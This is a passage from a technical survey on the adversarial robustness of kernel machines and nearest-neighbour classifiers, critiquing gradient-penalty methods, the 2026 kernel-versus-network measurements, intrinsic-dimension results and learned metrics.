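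The method protects against many feature-space changes that no input can produce. For a Gaussian machine with σ = 2, one training point at 0 and coefficient 1, moving an input from 0 to 0.1 lowers its score by 0.00125. Protecting against that move requires δ = 0.05, which allows the feature-space adversary to lower the score by 0.05, or 40 times as much. For the Laplace kernel, the same move requires δ = 0.31.

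The published conversion from δ to an input radius is also wrong for these kernels, because it uses the squared kernel distance where the theorem needs the distance itself. In this example, it gives a protected radius of 0.45 for δ = 0.05, but the correct value is 0.1.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested only regression and left classification for later. By the same argument, the support vector machine's loss would become max(0, 1 − yf(x) + δ‖f‖). Each training point would have its own perturbation budget, instead of sharing one with the other points as in Xu and colleagues' work.

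### Penalising the gradient

Yadav and colleagues work with changes to the input but treat the score as a straight line near each training point. An ℓ∞ change of up to ε can then alter the score by at most ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute slopes in all coordinates. For two classes and logistic loss, they minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))) + ε Σ ‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The best function no longer has the ordinary kernel machine form. Since the penalty involves slopes at the training points, the solution also needs the derivatives of the kernel there:

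f(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i) + Σ β_i · ∇K(x, x_i),

where the gradient is with respect to x_i and each β_i is a list of d coefficients. For a 28 by 28 image, that is 785 coefficients per training point instead of one. With several classes, Yadav and colleagues share most of these coefficients between classes, but the training problem is then no longer convex. Training on Fashion-MNIST took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression.

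The straight-line approximation can underestimate how much a perturbation changes the score. In the one-point example, the score has zero slope at the training point, so the penalty there is zero for any ε, but moving an input from 0 to 2 lowers its score by 0.39. A machine's score can have zero slope at every training point and its label can still change a short distance away, so the method gives no certificate of robustness.

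The method also penalises some points too heavily. To keep the two-class problem convex, Yadav and colleagues replace the slope of the logistic loss with its largest possible value, 1, although the actual slope is below 0.01 at a correctly labelled point with a score of 5. Finally, the method needs a kernel that can be differentiated twice, which excludes the Laplace kernel because of its sharp peak.

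### The 2026 measurements

Yadav and colleagues also compared a range of kernel machines and neural networks under attack. They used five image datasets, including KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a rebuilt version of MNIST), and three tabular datasets. The kernel machines used ridge regression, logistic regression or the support vector machine's loss. The networks included fully connected networks, a small convolutional network called LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. For each type of model, they chose the settings with the highest accuracy on unperturbed validation data.

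The two white-box attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, one with 100 steps of fixed size and the other with an adaptive step size. Yadav and colleagues report the lower of the two accuracies. They also ran SPSA, a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs and estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of slightly different images.

The table shows the percentage of KMNIST test images labelled correctly under ℓ∞ changes of up to each radius, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

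| Classifier | No change | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace ridge regression | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplace logistic regression | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Laplace support vector machine | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| LeNet | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.05 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than networks with standard training. On KMNIST, however, both convolutional networks did better than every kernel machine in the table at 8/255, and the Laplace machines were ahead only at larger radii. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage appeared at a much smaller radius. At 8/255, Laplace ridge regression kept 66.3%, LeNet 26.9% and WideResNet almost nothing.

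Gaussian logistic regression stood out, keeping 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at a perturbation of 40/255. Gaussian ridge regression kept 12.5%, and the Gaussian support vector machine kept 16.2% according to the main text, although the detailed results give the 3.9% shown above. LeNet and a fully connected network, both trained on adversarial examples, kept 28.0% and 20.1%.

The comparison with those two networks is uneven because Yadav and colleagues trained them against changes of up to 16/255 but tested them at 40/255, two and a half times that radius. Networks trained at 40/255 might have done much better. A second measurement depends less on the choice of test radius. For each of 423 KMNIST images, they searched for the smallest change that made each model misclassify it. For the median image, this change was nearly twice as large for logistic regression as for the adversarially trained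 networks, but the search relied on the same gradient attacks.

Logistic regression is also somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian version labelled 87.0% correctly, compared with 90.3% for Laplace ridge regression and 93.6% for WideResNet.

Gaussian logistic regression trained with the gradient penalty was 88.4% accurate on unperturbed KMNIST images and 82.4% accurate at a perturbation radius of 20/255. The ordinary version was still 73.4% accurate at 40/255 and would be at least as accurate at 20/255, so the penalty can have added at most about nine percentage points at 20/255.

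The advantage was weaker on the harder images of CIFAR-10, where Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as deer against trucks. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to 4 percentage points, but LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 changes and more robust under ℓ∞ changes.

The results on tabular data were also mixed. The attack had to keep each altered record plausible, and the accuracies cover only the records that stayed plausible. At the largest radius, ridge regression was more accurate than the network on bank marketing data (86% against 65%) but less accurate on census data about adults' incomes (40% against 60%).

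### Misleading gradients

The white-box attack made one random feature classifier look more robust than it was. This type of classifier approximates a kernel machine by replacing the kernel with many randomly chosen waves. With the Laplace kernel and 50,000 waves, it kept 71.2% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 under the white-box attack, but only 8.1% under SPSA. SPSA uses less information about the classifier and should not do better, so the white-box attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

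Yadav and colleagues attribute this to how the Laplace version samples its waves. Some of the waves have extremely high frequencies, which add fine ripples to the score, so the exact gradient mostly reflects the nearest ripple. SPSA smooths out the ripples by comparing the scores of images a small distance apart.

SPSA was always the weaker attack on the exact kernel machines that Yadav and colleagues tested this way, and they take this as evidence that the gradients were not misleading. The result is evidence against ripples, but not against the problem in the two-point example, where the score falls fastest in an unhelpful direction and SPSA would estimate the same direction. Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack was designed for this case, but none of the attacks in the 2026 comparison works that way. Yadav and colleagues mention the earlier finding that shorter length scales made gradient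 descent fail, but not the attack that overcame this failure.

The 73.4% result therefore needs a further check. The black-box results for Gaussian logistic regression cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, and even an SPSA result on KMNIST would not rule out this possibility.

### Why smoother kernels did worse

Yadav and colleagues also varied the kernel, using ridge regression. The Matérn family has a smoothness parameter ν, which gives the Laplace kernel at ν = 1/2 and approaches the Gaussian kernel as ν grows. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but there was no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. Longer length scales generally made Laplace machines less robust too, while their effect on Gaussian machines varied between datasets.

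The norm certificate guarantees that a Gaussian machine's label stays the same within |f(x)|σ/‖f‖ of x. If the norm is fixed, this radius grows with σ, which seems to predict the opposite, but the norm can change with σ. Suppose a Gaussian machine must score +1, −1 and +1 at the points −1, 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest-norm function that does so for several length scales, with radii for the outer points, which are the closest to a boundary.

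| Length scale σ | RKHS norm | Certified radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 46.0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Above σ = 1 the norm grows faster than the length scale, so the certified radius shrinks. The true radius also shrinks, but far less. The boundary lies almost halfway between neighbouring points when the length scale is short, as it does for 1-NN, and moves towards the outer points when the length scale is long. The measurements therefore don't contradict the certificate, and shorter length scales may bring some real robustness. Robust accuracies alone can't show whether the norms of the fitted image classifiers grew in this way.

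Hard-to-follow gradients could also explain the length-scale result, since they make machines with short length scales look more robust than they are. They explain the effect of ν poorly. At the same σ, the Laplace kernel falls off much more slowly at large distances than the Gaussian. In the two-point example with σ = 0.5, the far point's Laplace kernel value is 0.2% of the near point's, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for the Gaussian. The far point therefore has more influence on the direction of the attack. This should make Laplace machines easier to attack, but they were harder to attack in the measurements.

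Tuning for clean accuracy affects the main comparison because the most accurate length scale is often longer than the most robust one. It can't fully explain the results for ν, because Yadav and colleagues used the same σ and λ for every kernel and kept accuracy close to the best they had found. But changing ν changed locality as well as smoothness, since kernels with the same σ can decay at different rates. At a distance of 5σ, the Laplace kernel is 0.007 and the Gaussian is 0.000004.

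An attack that doesn't depend on the slope near the test image would help distinguish between these explanations. It could start from a training image of another class and move back towards the test image, or reuse adversarial examples made for a machine with a longer length scale. Han and Rubinstein found that adversarial examples made for one Gaussian machine fooled others trained on different MNIST images 65% to 72% of the time.

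### Why fitting the labels did little harm

Kernel ridge regression with a small penalty nearly interpolates its training labels, which should make it fragile according to Peng and Yang's theorem. Yadav and colleagues remark that their own results suggest otherwise. However, the extra error in the theorem comes from the largest noise value within the adversary's reach, and is zero without noise. Most images in these datasets have one clear label, so there is little noise to fit.

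Experiments with Laplace ridge regression give some indirect support for this. Small and moderate values of the ridge penalty λ made little difference to robustness. If fitted noise were the main weakness, a moderate increase in λ should have helped, because it leaves more of the noise unfitted. Much larger penalties improved robustness to large changes to the input on three of the four datasets, but reduced ordinary accuracy.

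The distance between classes probably helps as well. The largest ℓ∞ change in the 2026 tests was 55/255, or 0.22, while in the earlier measurements every MNIST test image was at least 0.81 from any training image with a different label. A change of 0.22 could not have turned a test image into one of those training images, which is the attack the theorem relies on.

The most robust machine, a kernel logistic regression that Yadav and colleagues trained in gradient steps, may not interpolate its training data. Its lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs would be consistent with stopping training well before the model had fitted every label.

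Deliberately flipping some training labels would test these explanations directly. Paleka and Sanyal did this with neural networks on MNIST, and the networks became vulnerable to small perturbations at ordinary sample sizes. At least for networks, then, distance from the mislabelled images was not enough protection.

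## Dimension, coverage and the choice of distance

A gap between the classes keeps a test input away from training points with other labels, but a nearest-neighbour rule also needs training points with the right label close by. The triangle certificate guarantees that the 1-NN prediction stays correct after any move of length a if the nearest training point in any other class is more than 2a farther from the input than the nearest training point in the input's own class.

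The classes in CIFAR-10 are separated, yet Seoul National University's *Lecture 2. First Approaches for Image Classification*, adapted from a Stanford course, reports that 1-NN on raw pixels has an accuracy of 38.6% with ℓ1 distance and 35.4% with ℓ2 distance. Park and colleagues found an accuracy of 18.2% with ℓ∞ distance. In one of the lecture's examples, the training image closest to a horse's head is a red car, presumably because of the black background.

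### How many points it takes to cover a region

Suppose the classes are 0.5 apart, so that r = 0.25, and the rule should withstand perturbations of up to 0.125. Then every input needs a training point of its own class within 0.25. The table shows how many training points this takes for a class filling a unit cube. The second column gives the number for a regular grid, and the third gives a lower bound for any arrangement, which is the volume of the cube divided by the volume of a ball of radius 0.25.

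| Dimension | Points in a grid | Lower limit for any arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 195 |
| 10 | 280 million | 410,000 |
| 20 | 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹³ |

Random sampling would require even more training points, because some of them would land close together. A rule that is allowed to fail on a few inputs needs fewer.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and a training set cannot cover a cube of that dimension. If 50,000 training points were spread evenly over the unit cube, their average distance from a test point would be about 22.6, and the nearest would be about 21.7 away, only 4% closer than average. Nearest-neighbour rules work at all on images because images occupy a tiny part of that cube.

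### Data near a low-dimensional surface

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as a surface of dimension k inside a space of much higher dimension d. An adversary can push an input off the surface, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube around the surface. The tube has dimension d even when the surface is a curve.

Let the class surfaces be 2r apart. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that 1-NN is correct everywhere within distance a of the surfaces if every position on them has a training point within 2(r − a). Setting the earlier safe radius, r − ρ/2, equal to a and solving for ρ, the distance to the nearest training point, gives the same bound. Their new contribution is a count of the training points needed. Because these points have to cover only the surfaces, the number for a flat surface grows exponentially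 with its dimension k and does not depend on the input dimension d.

Their second result compares 1-NN with a learner that is guaranteed correct only inside balls of radius r around the training points. They use this learner as a model of training on perturbed inputs. Take two parallel flat surfaces 2 apart, so that r = 1, and moves of up to 0.5:

- The worst move for 1-NN is straight towards the other surface, at right angles to its own. If the nearest training point of the input's class is δ away along the surface, it is then √(0.25 + δ²) away, while the other class is at least 1.5 away. The rule is safe for δ up to 1.41.
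- The ball learner needs the moved input to stay within 1 of a training point, so δ can be at most 0.87.

For k = 10, the ball learner therefore needs about 135 times as many training points. The balls also fill very little of the tube in high dimensions. By the paper's formula, balls around a grid covering a flat two-dimensional surface in 3,072 dimensions fill at most 0.1% of the tube of the same radius. The comparison is a pessimistic one for trained networks, though, because it lets the learner behave arbitrarily outside the balls, which a network does not do.

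If all the training points lie on one flat surface, moving an input a distance h perpendicular to that surface adds h² to every squared Euclidean distance, so the order of its neighbours and the 1-NN prediction stay the same. The prediction of a Gaussian kernel machine without an added constant also stays the same, because the move multiplies every kernel value by the same positive factor and so preserves the sign of the score. The Laplace kernel does not have this property.

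Neural networks have no such protection. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves for two-layer networks that extra dimensions around the data surface do not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs but make a normally trained network easier to attack in directions that leave the surface.

All this assumes that each point on a surface has a single label, known with certainty. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) therefore presents the 1-NN guarantee as complementing Wang and colleagues' theorem, which covers uncertain labels and requires a large k.

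### Intrinsic dimension and the size of a perturbation

Real data rarely come with a known surface, but the distances from a point to its neighbours give an estimate of the dimension around it. Let F(t) be the probability that a random input lies within distance t of x. The local intrinsic dimension at x is the limit of

t F′(t) / F(t)

as t shrinks to zero. If F(t) is proportional to t^m, as it is for data spread evenly over a flat m-dimensional surface, the result is m.

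Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, asked how far an adversary has to move a test input x towards a chosen point z to make z its nearest neighbour. Suppose z starts as the k-th nearest neighbour in expectation, meaning that a ball around x reaching out to z has probability k/n. Their theorem says that for large n it is enough to cover slightly more than a fraction

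1 − (2k)^(−2/m)

of the distance to z, where m is the local intrinsic dimension and the fraction has to be below 1/2. For k = 100, the fraction is 0.41 when m = 20, 0.19 when m = 50 and 0.10 when m = 100.

The proof compares three balls. The first two are centred on x and z, and each has probability 1/(2n). The third is centred on the new position after the move and just reaches z. It fits inside the union of the first two, so its probability is at most 1/n and it contains at most one training point on average. In high dimensions, balls with very different probabilities have almost the same radius. For k = 100 and m = 50, the ball around x with probability 1/(2n) has 90% of the radius of the ball with probability 100/n. The balls around x and z therefore overlap heavily, and a short move is enough.

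In simulations with up to a billion Gaussian points in 2 to 1,000 dimensions, the fraction needed to turn the 1,000th neighbour into the nearest fell as either the dimension or the number of points, n, grew. With a billion image descriptors (short numerical summaries of image patches), only 22 of 10,000 test queries needed more than the theorem's fraction. Network features from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 showed the same downward trend, but many queries needed more than the theorem's fraction. Amsaleg and colleagues attributed this to training sets too small for the theorem, which applies to large n.

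A later version, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020), covers search results in general, including attacks that push a point down the ranking. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) disputes one of its theorems, which states that a relative move just above 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/m) is sure to bring a point from rank k_x to rank k_t. Furon derived the full distribution of the required move for very large datasets, and under that distribution a move of exactly this size succeeds only some of the time. The chance of moving a point from rank 100 to rank 1 is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, whatever the dimension.

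The corrected distribution closely fitted six large datasets, four of them with a billion points each. But the dimension estimates and the required moves came from the same lists of distances, so some of the link between them results from how they were calculated. The main calculation also moves a stored point towards a fixed query. This is a threat to a search engine, but an adversary facing a classifier usually can't change the training data.

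In classification, changing the nearest neighbour changes the predicted label only if the new neighbour has a different label. With r-separated classes and fixed k, all k nearest neighbours share the input's label once n is large enough, so reordering them does not change the prediction. The theorem matters where differently labelled points lie close together, or where training points are so sparse that other classes appear among the first few neighbours, as they do for CIFAR-10 pixels.

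### High dimension does not rule out robustness

According to some theories, high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable. The argument works for inputs spread evenly over a large region. For example, if two classes each occupy half of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one input in ten million is more than 0.1 from the boundary, even with the best boundary, the equator.

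Pal, Sulam and Vidal object in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that natural data are not spread like this. They show that a robust classifier exists if each class has almost all its probability in a set that fills a tiny share of the volume, and if those sets don't overlap when enlarged by the perturbation radius. They also show that robustness requires some concentration of this kind. For example, if two classes lie on parallel lines 2 apart, the boundary halfway between them is 1 away from every input, whether the space has two dimensions or 3,072.

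Like the separation theorem, their result shows that a classifier exists, but a training set may still be too small to find it. It is also unsettled how well the even-spread assumption or its alternatives describe real data. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that researchers have rarely checked the assumptions behind high-dimensional explanations of adversarial examples.

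### When accuracy is cheap and robustness is not

Nearest-neighbour rules need more examples in higher dimensions because the examples must cover the input space. Linear rules do not need this coverage. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) showed that, when the classes are far apart, whether a linear rule can learn robustness from few examples depends on the size of the perturbations relative to the gap between the classes.

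They consider data for which some linear classifier has astuteness 1 at radius r. Let R be the diameter of the data divided by the ℓ2 margin, the distance from the best flat boundary to the nearest input. With n training examples, the classifier with the largest margin on the training set has an expected error of at most order R²/n, which does not depend on the dimension d. But for every learning method and every n, some distribution with R bounded by a constant greater than 20 gives an expected adversarial risk of at least order d/n. Going from 784 to 3,072 dimensions roughly quadruples this lower bound but does not change the bound on expected error.

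In the plane, if r is as large as the gap between the classes allows, many lines separate the classes with perfect accuracy, but only one is perfectly robust. Finding that line requires training points close to the inner edge of each class, and the number of such points needed grows with the dimension. The most accurate and the most robust classifiers can both reach zero error here, whereas earlier lower bounds of this type used overlapping Gaussian classes, where the two have different error rates to begin with.

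The risk bound again does not depend on the dimension if a margin remains between the classes after each is enlarged by r in every direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach an adversarial risk of order R_r²/n, where R_r is the diameter of the enlarged classes divided by that margin. They use a variant of the perceptron, a method for fitting a linear rule. The variant goes through the training points, moves each to the worst position within distance r, and corrects the rule whenever it mislabels the moved point.

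A kernel version has the same guarantee, with the margin measured in the kernel's feature space. Its main weakness is that the worst position, which a simple formula gives for a linear rule, is harder to find for a curved score. The guarantee also becomes useless as the size of the perturbations in feature space approaches the margin. Whether the d/n lower bound also holds for kernels is an open question.

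The cover condition for 1-NN has the same slack. As a approaches r, the permitted distance 2(r − a) shrinks to zero and the required number of training points grows without limit.

### The adversary's norm and the classifier's distance

So far the adversary and the classifier have mostly used the same distance, but in image experiments they often use different ones. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 and an ℓ2 norm of (8/255)√3072, or about 1.74. For a Euclidean 1-NN rule, the triangle certificate covers every such change only if the nearest image of another class is at least 3.48 farther away than the nearest image of the predicted class.

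That conversion gives the worst-case ℓ∞ distance. The exact ℓ∞ distance to the bisector between two training images equals the ℓ2 distance divided by √3072, about 55, only if the two images differ by the same amount in every value. If they differ equally in 300 values and agree in the rest, the divisor is √300, about 17, and the ℓ∞ distance is more than three times what the conversion gives.

The distance a classifier uses also determines where its boundary lies. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes on concentric spheres. With dense training data, 1-NN puts its boundary where the two classes are equally far away under the distance it uses. For spheres of radius 1 and 2 in 784 dimensions, the boundary under Euclidean distance is a sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 away from every input. Under ℓ∞ distance, the boundary comes within 0.06 of the inner sphere, measured in ℓ2 distance.

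Their example does not quite establish their conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. The spheres are 1/28 apart in ℓ∞ distance at their closest, so no boundary can guarantee robustness to ℓ∞ changes larger than half of that, 0.018. The Euclidean boundary also achieves this maximum, so choosing ℓ∞ distance in this case gives up ℓ2 robustness without improving worst-case ℓ∞ robustness. However, they cite experiments from 2018 that do show the conflict in networks, where one model kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but 8% under ℓ∞ attacks.

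None of these distances measures how similar two images are in content. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes an attempt to remove near-copies of test images from a training set. Near-copies in different colours could be farther apart in ℓ2 distance than completely different images, so no distance threshold worked, and the researchers had to inspect the closest candidates by eye.

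### Learned distances

Metric learning tries to fix this by fitting the distance to the data. *Learning a metric for class-conditional KNN* (2016) describes a standard method, neighbourhood components analysis, which looks for the linear map of the inputs that makes a smoothed version of k-NN most accurate.

A distance that makes a classifier more accurate can also make it less robust. Suppose a training point with label 0 is at (0, 0) and one with label 1 is at (0.2, 2). With Euclidean distance, an input at (0, 0) has a robustness radius of 1.0. Now suppose the metric stretches the first feature tenfold, perhaps because that feature separates the classes well elsewhere. The prediction at (0, 0) is the same, but the radius, still measured in Euclidean distance, falls to 0.2 because a small change in the first feature now moves the input a large distance under the new metric.

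In *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020), Wang, Liu and colleagues found that metrics trained for accuracy could be less robust than Euclidean distance. They instead trained a linear map to enlarge the certified radii. This lowered both the certified error and the error under attack, without raising ordinary error compared with earlier metric-learning methods.

For a linear map, the certificate is still easy to compute because the boundary between two training points stays flat in the original input space. Neural network features don't generally preserve this flatness, which leaves the Lipschitz bound that Khan and colleagues used, ρ/L, where ρ is the radius in feature space and L limits how much the network can stretch distances. If the nearest training image of the predicted class is at feature distance 6 and the nearest of any other class is at 10, ρ is 2. With L = 50, the guaranteed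 ℓ2 radius is 0.04, far below the 1.74 needed to cover ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

Measurements of networks suggest that L can be very large. Yang and colleagues searched around each CIFAR-10 test image for the greatest change in a network's outputs per unit of ℓ∞ change in the input. The average was 426 for a normally trained network and 8 for the smoothest network trained for robustness. Under attack, the normally trained network's accuracy fell to zero, while the smoothest robust network's was 52.3%. Such a search can miss the steepest direction and underestimate L, so these values can't be used as L in a certificate.

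### Nearest neighbours on network features

Papernot and McDaniel proposed *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) partly as a defence. The method finds an input's nearest training images at each layer of a network and checks whether their labels agree. They reasoned that an altered image that the final layer misclassifies should still have neighbours of its true class in earlier layers, and that this disagreement would reveal the alteration.

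The nearest-neighbour lookup does not limit how far a small pixel change can move an image's features. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner used their smoothed attack to move an image's features towards those of training images from another class. The attack succeeded against the deep k-nearest-neighbour defence and was considerably stronger than earlier attacks on it.

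Image search has the same weakness. Furon describes work in which an altered picture of a flower retrieved pictures of the Eiffel Tower, and gives two causes. Small changes to an image can easily corrupt the features a network produces, and a small move among those features can replace the nearest neighbours. The first cause corresponds to a large L and the second to a small ρ.

Features remain the usual choice because they bring images of the same class together. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) takes them from the second-to-last layer of the network, arguing that earlier layers have more dimensions and capture meaning less well. It also describes neighbour search on raw pixels as highly sensitive, often failing under minor noise. Such noise may change which image ranks first, but a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction stays the same if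 the new neighbour has the same label as the old one.

Better features therefore solve the coverage problem but bring back stretching. This affected both Khan and colleagues' prototype classifier and Voráček and Hein's LPIPS-based classifier on CIFAR-10.
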